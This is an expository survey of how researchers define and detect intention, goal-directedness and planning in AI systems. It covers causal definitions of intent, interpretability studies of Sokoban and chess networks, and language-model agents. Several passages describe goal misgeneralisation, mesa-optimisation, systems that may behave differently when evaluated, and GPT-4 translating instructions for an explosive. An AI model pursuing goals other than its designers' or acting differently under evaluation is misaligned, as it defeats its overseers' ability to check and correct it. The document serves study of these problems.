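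An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing people the exact value of every option at every step, so that reconsidering took no effort. If people then no longer stuck to their plans after setbacks, saving effort would be the best explanation. If they still stuck to their plans, even after long practice with the display, commitment would have some other source, which the experimenter could look for by adding or removing partners and temptations.

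For machines, the comparison can be made exactly on a 4 by 4 grid. One agent recalculates the best move at every step, with no limit on computation. The other uses the same values but has an intention store that resists reconsideration. If each acts alone and has stable preferences, the store cannot raise the second agent's score. The informative trials are those in which the agent has a partner it will meet only once, or in which discounting reverses its preferences partway through. If the committed agent scored higher there, using its initial preferences to judge the discounting case, then intentions would provide a benefit that no amount of computation can replace.

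The recalculating agent would probably close the gap if it fixed its whole policy in advance and followed it to the end. But an agent that follows its earlier policy when a fresh calculation favours another move has also made a commitment.

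## Can intentions be identified from behaviour alone?

A bold robot and a cautious one make the same moves towards hole B until something on the grid changes. An experimenter who cannot look inside them can still change the grid and watch how they respond. Several researchers have built definitions of intention and goal-directedness on this idea. These definitions differ in what the experimenter changes and how much she must assume about the system beforehand.

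### Would another action do as well?

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer the action it took had some other action been certain to produce the same outcome.

In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth -4, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 6, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so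 he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

The case of the dentist's patient, which caused trouble for Cohen and Levesque, is now easy to resolve. She would still get the filling even if staying at home hurt as much, so she does not intend the pain. Means do count as intended. A robot fetching coffee must get beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If the result of any step were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them.

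The simple definition fails when someone acts for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs her 5, so giving is worth 4. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 3 and she would still give, so on the simple definition she intends none of them. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action at least as good. Any two of the benefits would make keeping the money worth 6, and each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but she does not intend to receive it, because removing it from any set makes no difference.

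The definition needs another change to account for chance. A spy sends false signals that lead submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and sails into the minefield anyway. The spy wanted this but did not cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in particular settings, where a setting specifies the result of every chance event, and again they look for the smallest set that is enough. This excludes the settings in which the submarine would have hit the mines whatever the spy did.

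The definition also depends on what the agent believes. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not believe that hitting the pedestrian will kill his uncle, so he does not intend to kill him in that way.

### The earlier definition

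Ward and colleagues were revising a two-stage definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the first stage, an agent intends to affect something if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether he lives. In the second stage, the agent intends the result with the highest expected utility among those she thought possible. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend his death.

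The second stage goes wrong when the best result is outside the agent's control. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommendation system that scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running. The system cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the earlier definition it intends this result because it is the best possible one. The system does show people addictive videos to keep them watching while they are awake, yet this does not count as intended because it is only the second-best result. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the system intends to keep users watching but does not intend them to fall asleep.

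Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5,000,000, but that it sounds strange to say she intends to. Under the newer definition from Ward and colleagues, if her ticket wins, she won intentionally, because buying it caused the win and she would not have bought it if the money had been coming anyway. Ward and colleagues allow this on purpose. They want a definition that could be used in law, where long odds should not excuse someone who was aiming at a result.

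Both definitions depend on choices made by the person applying them, including which alternatives to compare an action with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. The effort subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7. Compared with having no job, he intends both results, because having no job would still be worth less than 7 if it brought him only one of them. Compared with a job that pays the same but pleases his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would get the money either way.

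We also have to choose which events to distinguish. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five other people. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, she intends the collision but not the death. If we treat them as one event, she intends the death.

### Testing without knowing the utilities

An experimenter usually doesn't know what a system believes or values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, under which a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when the experimenter guarantees that outcome. On the grid, she could arrange for the robot to receive B's reward wherever it goes, and tell it so. A robot that searches a model would go to A instead and collect the 6 there as well. A Q-learner with fixed values would still go to B, so by this definition it did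 not intend to get B's reward. This is close to the devaluation test, except that the experimenter guarantees the outcome instead of making it worthless.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the original one if the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible intervention on its surroundings. They must also assume that it keeps its original policy instead of the alternative only when it gains by doing so. These are strong assumptions about any real system. They cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system which adapts this well must have a causal model of its surroundings. Assuming robust optimality therefore means assuming much of what a sceptic would want the experiment to establish.

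Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to two agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. The other agent had trained with coins in many places. It took the coin in front of it and no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes, so for the first agent the test shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason.

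Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that some outcome was guaranteed. They counted its policy as changed if the meaning of its reply changed. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

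In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first got the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to the fruit.

One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the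 user mentioned C-4.

The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and gave the model new information, so either could explain the refusal. A control could separate them. If GPT-4 also refused a user who said that he did not know how to make C-4, the mention of the explosive, rather than the guaranteed outcome, would explain the refusal. The banana test's result is more convincing because the apple served as this kind of control.

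If any change in output counts as a change of policy, systems that are not robustly optimal also qualify as having intentions. A thermostat leaves the heating off when sunshine has already warmed the room, so by this standard it intends the room to be warm. Excluding the thermostat because only its input changed, and not its rule, would also exclude GPT-4, whose weights stay fixed while the prompt changes.

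### Changing what actions do

The thermostat fails a different test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also fails, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

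Their example of an agent is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter changes the floor so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left to end up on the right.

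We can do the same to the robot by crossing its wires so that the command "east" moves it west. If we tell a model-based robot about the change, it commands "west" four times and reaches B. A Q-learner with fixed values commands "east", moves next to A, commands "east" again and falls into A. If it were still learning, it would eventually correct its values. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the fixed policy it produces. Butlin would still call the fixed Q-learner an agent because of how it acquired its values.

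The method can also separate ends from means. The experimenter cuts the link between an event and its usual effects, then changes how the system's actions affect that event. If the system still adapts, the event is one of its ends. The coffee robot would stop adapting to changes in how it can get beans if beans no longer led to coffee, so getting beans is only a means.

As with the earlier definitions, the answer depends on what the experimenter includes in her model. If she leaves out the system's real goal, the method labels the events leading up to it as the goal instead. The model's level of detail can also change the number of agents identified. Some reinforcement learners have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates their value, and these count as two agents in a detailed model but one in a coarser model.

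### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Dennett thought we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much it helps. They take a utility function the system might be pursuing and model how agents at each level of competence would pursue it. For each level, they choose the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility, so that they assume nothing else about the agent. Their measure is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than a random guess does.

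Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeker gives a probability of 0.8 to the move towards the cheese and 0.2 to the other move. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual move is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

For a random guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and one that moved at random would score 0.

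A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a negative sign in such cases if we want to distinguish avoidance from pursuit. Longer tasks allow higher scores, since each choice adds evidence. Our robot chooses among four directions on each of four squares on its way to B, so it can score up to 4 ln 4, or about 5.5.

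If the utility function is unknown, the experimenter can search a family of functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues did this on a small grid where an agent had to cross to the far side without falling off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the target area in steps, and measured an optimal policy at each size. As the target grew from one square to its largest size, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well by chance. But the score for the best-fitting function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a function that rewarded only that part predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

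The measure has to exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise it faces the triviality objection, because any fixed policy perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a system's reward function from its behaviour, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as the grid with the cliff shows. Suppose an observer sees our robot head east from every square between the two holes. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would do this whenever B was worth more than about 1.52 times as much as A. Rewards of 10 for B and 6 for A fit, and so do rewards of 100 and 1, although a robot with the second pair would travel much further to reach B. Even rewards of 0 for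 everything fit, because then every policy is optimal. The observer also has to assume that the robot is trying to maximise its reward, because a robot that minimised the same rewards with their signs reversed would make the same moves.

The observer can narrow the range by moving B further away, one square at a time, until the robot switches to A. Our robot chooses B when B is six steps away, but A when B is seven steps away. At a discount of 0.9, B must therefore be worth between 1.52 and 1.69 times as much as A, and the true figure is 1.67. But this calculation assumes that the robot knows where B is each time, makes no mistakes and discounts at 0.9. If it discounted at 0.8, the same switch would mean that B was worth between 2.4 and 3.1 times as much as A.

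Some differences between reward functions would not show up however she rearranged the grid. Suppose the robot receives an extra 2.7 for entering the square next to B and loses 3 for leaving it. On the way to B, the gain comes on the third move and the loss on the fourth, so after discounting they cancel: 0.9² × 2.7 − 0.9³ × 3 = 0. They also cancel on any other route through that square, so the robot's choice of route can't reveal whether its rewards include this gain and loss.

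Behaviour can still help distinguish some rival goals, because they predict different actions in some situations. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same moves as long as the coin was always at the far end, but different moves once the coin was placed elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour in one environment. They also think that examining a network's internal workings could eventually do this better than studying its behaviour.

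### Intent in law

Courts cannot observe intent directly, so they routinely infer it from patterns of conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that they treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for a culpable state of mind. If someone designed a system's reward function to get round copyright protection, for example, that would be direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe, though it would show the designer's intent most clearly.

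Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, draw on American case law and philosophy for what they call the Functional Intentionality Test. An evaluator scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

1. Purpose: it keeps to a stable objective.
2. Foresight: it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
3. Volition: it starts things without being prompted.
4. Temporal commitment: it keeps its plans over time and through interruptions.
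5. Coherence: its steps and explanations fit its ends.

The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels, and systems on higher levels need closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer and revises them without being asked. They score it at about 3.0, which puts it on the second-highest level, and recommend that the lawyer approve the most important clauses. They have not yet validated the test, and they warn that a system might behave differently when someone is evaluating it.

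Averaging also hides the differences that matter most here. A system that scored 0 on temporal commitment and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, which would put it on the same level as the contract system. This may be acceptable for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but the temporal commitment score matters much more than the average for deciding whether the system has intentions in Bratman's sense.

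The legal concept of intent is also broader than Ward and colleagues' definition. Under their definition, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers. A court may hold that the bomber intended the deaths indirectly because they were almost certain. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents in MDPs to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm.

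### Commitment has to be measured over time

These methods capture different senses of "intention":

| Method | What it detects | Closest sense of "intention" |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | which outcomes the agent acted for | the intention with which it acts |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | which outcomes it acted for, and whether it meant to act | the intention with which it acts; acting intentionally |
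| Kenton and colleagues | whether it would adapt if its actions had other effects | acting intentionally, in a weak sense |
| MacDermott and colleagues | how well a goal predicts what it does | the intention with which it acts, by degrees |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | five features combined in one score | all three, including intention for the future |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are listed under "acting intentionally" because they also define when an agent intends the action itself, and they require that the agent had an alternative. They argue that Davidson's climber did not intend to let go, because he had no choice left when his hands slipped.

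Only Chiappetta and Mahari's fourth dimension tests whether a system sticks to what it has decided. Ward and colleagues say their definition also captures commitment, because it applies to a whole policy and so covers the agent's future actions. But a cautious robot's policy also covers its future actions, including turning aside as soon as a better hole opens. The bold robot and the cautious one can both intend to reach B under this definition.

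To measure commitment, an experimenter has to offer the robot the same choice before and after it has settled on B. Suppose that before it sets out, the robot prefers any new hole that is better than B. Once it is on its way, she opens a new hole again, allowing for the shorter distance to B. If the robot now turns aside only for a hole that is better by at least 2, that difference measures its commitment. For the cautious robot, the difference would be 0. She should also close B for good, because a robot with a fixed instruction to roll four squares east would ignore every new hole but would not give up when B closed.

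A robot with no intention store could produce the same results if its designer had added a penalty of 2 for changing direction. The experimenter could detect this by putting a crate in the row, because the penalty would then also apply to a detour towards B. If the penalty were for changing holes, the crate would make no difference, but the robot would need a record of which hole it had chosen. The two bold robots that headed for different holes from the same square differed in this record. Behaviour over time can therefore reveal that a system keeps such a record, even if it can't reveal what form the record takes.

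## Goals and plans found inside trained game-playing networks

An experimenter can read and change every number a neural network computes. If a network controls the robot, she can search those numbers for a record of the hole the robot has chosen, but the numbers aren't labelled. Most of the networks in this section learned by model-free methods, so their designers gave them a reward but no model of the game, no planner and no place to store a goal. Any goals or plans inside them must have come from training.

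### Probes and interventions

When a network receives an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to read some variable from the activations. For our robot, she could record the activations on many runs and label each record with the hole the robot later reached. She would then look for weights w that make the weighted sum of the activations high on runs that end at B and low on runs that end at A. If this probe predicts the destination on new runs, the activations contain information about where the robot is going.

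The network may still not use that information. The probe itself might be computing the destination from the robot's position, so researchers keep their probes simple and train a second one on the raw input for comparison. Even if the network does compute the destination, the result may have no effect on the wheels, just as the temperature of the robot's processor might predict where the robot is going without steering it.

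To find out whether the network uses the information, the experimenter has to change the activations. She adds the weights w to them so that the probe reads "B", and watches whether the robot turns east. This is the same experiment as replacing "reach B" with "reach A" in a BDI robot's intention store, except that in a network she first has to find where the goal is stored.

A probe can predict what a network will do from information that the network makes little use of. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way the player in a puzzle game would leave each square. It scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but editing the activations to change the probe's prediction produced the intended move only 7% of the time. A probe for the movement of boxes scored 86, and edits based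 on it worked 49% of the time.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers first noticed unintended goals in agents' behaviour. In 2022, for example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that CoinRun agents still ran to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere, getting past obstacles as competently as before. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designer did not intend.

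We can't infer from the reward function alone which goal an agent has learned. Its behaviour isn't fully conclusive either, because when a level ends on the right, an agent that aims for the end and an agent with a habit of moving right would do the same thing. A level that ends on the left would distinguish them, since only the first agent would turn round.

Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues looked inside a similar agent in 2023. It controlled a mouse in a maze, and in training the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, where a channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. They could often draw the mouse towards a spot with no cheese by raising a single activation in one of these channels.

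Training had given this network at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued. The edit shows that the network used its record of the cheese's position, but not that it had a separate state marking cheese as the thing to reach. Changing our robot's record of where B was would also change its path, even though its target stayed the same. On the five tests, the mouse gives better evidence of tracking than of a target.

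### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels for this research have four boxes and four targets in an 8 by 8 area.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC on this game. DRC has three layers of 32 channels each. It runs the layers three times before each move and carries their activations over to the next move. It plays about as well as agents with built-in planners, and it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first. Guez and colleagues argued that it plans, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

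Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, yet it did far better than a matching probe that used the board directly.

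When Bush and colleagues drew the readings for the boxes as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Some then changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the network's first route took a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few more passes through the network, a longer route avoiding the corridor replaced it. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

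To test whether these plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

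| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After successful edits, the plan that the probes decoded had also switched to the long route. This is strong evidence that the plan helps cause the moves, although the levels were simple and the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step.

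The 49% for boxes comes from a harder test that Taufeeque and colleagues ran on difficult standard levels. Many of their edits failed when the new move would have left a box stuck, which suggests that the network's next move depends on more than the plan for a single square. The figure rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when it can send the box in at least one of the three other directions without trapping it.

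### Time to think

The network's plans improve when it has extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers. Over those passes, the decoded plans became steadily better at predicting the player's later actions.

They also built levels containing a corridor with a target at its entrance and a box and another target at its far end. The player starts beside a second box, which it can push straight onto the entrance target, but doing so blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra time, but needed three extra steps to solve half of those with the longest, as we would expect if it had to search back from the far end of the corridor to detect the problem.

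On standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. They also found that the network creates extra time to plan. Near the start of a level, the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Bratman thought agents need intentions partly because deliberation takes time, and this network has learned to take that time despite the penalty for each step.

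### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that an experimenter can read the plan without a probe, because certain channels, which they call path channels, hold it directly. If a channel for "box moves right" is highly active at some square, a box that reaches that square will go right.

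Connections between the channels extend each route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Some channels store moves for much later in the level. For example, when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second move separately until the first is over. The researchers trained four other networks from different random starting points and found the same kinds of structure.

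The network builds routes backward from the targets, so its goal is to get boxes onto them. The reward function also penalises every step, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route is complete sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network in one level with two partly built routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7.

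Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. Its goal is close, but not identical, to what the reward function measures. The difference is harmless here, and the researchers could predict the odd choice of route from the mechanism before testing it.

These results may not extend to other networks. DRC's channels match the board square by square, which makes a plan easy to store and find, and Sokoban suits a search from both ends. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and preliminary signs of it in a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

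In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned. The agents had no web access and were not given Bush and colleagues' findings, but they recovered 75.8% of them on average. They were better at decoding the network's plans than at altering them, and they missed that it searches from both ends. The original paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data. But other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings, so memory probably does not fully explain the result.

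### Look-ahead in a chess network

DRC carries its activations from move to move, but a network without that kind of memory can also look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a network with a search through possible moves. They removed the search, leaving a network that takes a single position and gives a probability for each legal move. Unlike DRC, this network learned from a planner, by predicting which moves the full program's search would favour.

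Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside two squares that matter for obvious reasons, the same change to the next most important square would cut it only to about 37%. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

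The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the correct move at some earlier layer but did not choose it at the end. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

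The chess network has learned competing tendencies, like the mouse that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner. The result also shows why finding a plan inside a network is not enough to establish an intention. The network contained the winning line, which made the right move more likely, but it had not settled on that line.

### What a general agent must encode

The connections that extend routes in the Sokoban network record where a push will move a box, so training produced part of a model of the game. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode such a model. In their setting, an agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as the history so far. A goal can have several stages, such as "reach A, then reach B", and can offer alternatives, such as "reach A or reach B". The theorem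 makes two main assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
2. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who has the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability P, with an error of at most

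√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose our robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that a move east works 90% of the time, and that δ is 0.1. We can estimate the 90% to within 14 percentage points if the robot can handle goals with 11 stages, and to within 4.5 points if it can handle 101.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible ways of succeeding. For example, we could tell the robot that it will try to move east 100 times, and that its first action must be a bet on whether at most k attempts will work or more than k. A robot that is good at such goals will choose the likelier option. If we raise k until the robot changes its bet, it will switch at around 90, which shows that the move works about 90% of the time. Ramsey's method also infers probabilities from choices, but those are the agent's degrees of belief, which may be wrong. Here the estimate reflects the real environment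 because we assume that the agent succeeds.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the second assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals.

The theorem requires an agent to succeed at many different goals, so it does not cover a robot that has learned only to reach B. It also does not cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no model. They leave open what an agent would have to learn if it could see only part of its surroundings.

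The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing a good move for every goal and every history would satisfy the assumptions. We could extract the transition probabilities from it, although using the table involves no planning. The theorem also doesn't explain where goals come from, since someone else supplies the goal each time. It therefore supports the claim that capable agents represent how their environment works, but not that they have goals of their own or commit to them.

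### Stored plans and fresh plans

The chess network cannot have an intention that lasts from one move to the next. It receives only the current position, so its earlier computations don't affect its probabilities, and if it plays the second move of a combination, it has found the combination again.

The Sokoban network is a better candidate. Once it has a route for a box, other channels compute how the player can reach the box and push it along that route, which is a form of means-end reasoning. The strongest route also suppresses competing routes, much as an adopted plan filters out conflicting options. These are two of the three roles that Bratman gave to intentions.

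The network also relies on its stored plan. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their activations from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the other channels cut it by 10.5%. So the network does not make a complete new plan before every move. But this might only show that it keeps unfinished calculations, not that it resists reconsidering its plans. Routes grow one square at a time, so a long one can take several moves to build, and a network that started again each time would never complete it.

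There is a little evidence of resistance. Bush and colleagues added and removed walls while the network was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept its old route in two. A bold BDI robot behaves similarly, since it looks for another route when a crate blocks the row but ignores a slightly better hole. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. However, a network that failed to register the missing wall would also keep its old route, and two examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

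Another result is ambiguous. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped editing. In most cases the network went back to a better plan. It may have recalculated, or it may have returned to its original plan, because they had edited only the square where the box or player was and the rest of that plan may still have been in the activations.

On this evidence, the Sokoban network forms, stores, acts on and revises plans that nobody wrote for it. This covers much of what Bratman meant by an intention, but no one has yet shown that the network is committed to its plans.

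An experiment could test this by giving two copies of the network the same board but different histories. The first copy plays until it has settled on a route. The experimenter then removes a wall to open a shorter route, and starts a second copy, with its stored activations cleared, from the same position. She lets both copies compute for the same number of steps without moving, and uses probes to check that both copies' activations reflect the missing wall. She repeats this with new routes that save progressively more squares, starting from one, and with progressively more steps before the copies move.

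If both copies choose the new route equally often given enough time, the stored plan was only an unfinished computation. If the first copy needs a larger saving than the second before it switches, however much time it has, its earlier choice is keeping it on the old route. It should still switch when the saving is very large and find another way when a wall blocks its path, unlike a robot following a fixed instruction.

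## Agents built on language models

Agents built on language models often write their plans in English, so people can read them without the probes researchers needed to find plans in the Sokoban network's activations. But an agent may act without using the plan it wrote.

### A text predictor in a loop

Developers build these agents in three stages. They first train a network on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, a model might learn to continue "A cat is" with "an animal" 90% of the time and with "cute" 10% of the time (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*). Like AlexNet, the network learns from correct answers, not from the effects of its outputs.

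The developers then use reinforcement learning. People or programs score the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The result is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token.

Finally, a surrounding program runs the model in a loop. For our robot, the program sends the model an instruction to reach the best hole it can, a description of the grid, and a list of commands such as "move east". The model writes its reasoning and a command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Coscientist, a 2023 system for chemistry experiments, works this way. A user asks for a reaction, and the language model GPT-4 searches the web, writes code to calculate quantities and sends instructions to laboratory equipment.

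Such an agent has parts that resemble those of a BDI program, built around a policy that came from training:

| Part of the agent | Where it is | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | text | a goal in a BDI program |
| Tool results and saved notes | text | a belief store |
| A task list | text | an intention store, if later choices depend on it |
| Learned habits and knowledge | weights | a reinforcement learner's policy |

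No part of a language model lists utilities, so researchers who want to know whether it has any must infer them from its choices, as economists do with people.

The model's weights do not change during a run, and its activations depend only on the text it receives. So anything the agent needs from an earlier step must be in the text, or the model must work it out again. Some systems delete the model's reasoning after each step to save space. If the robot settled on hole B in a deleted passage, its past moves would be the only remaining evidence of that choice.

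### Whether the model believes anything

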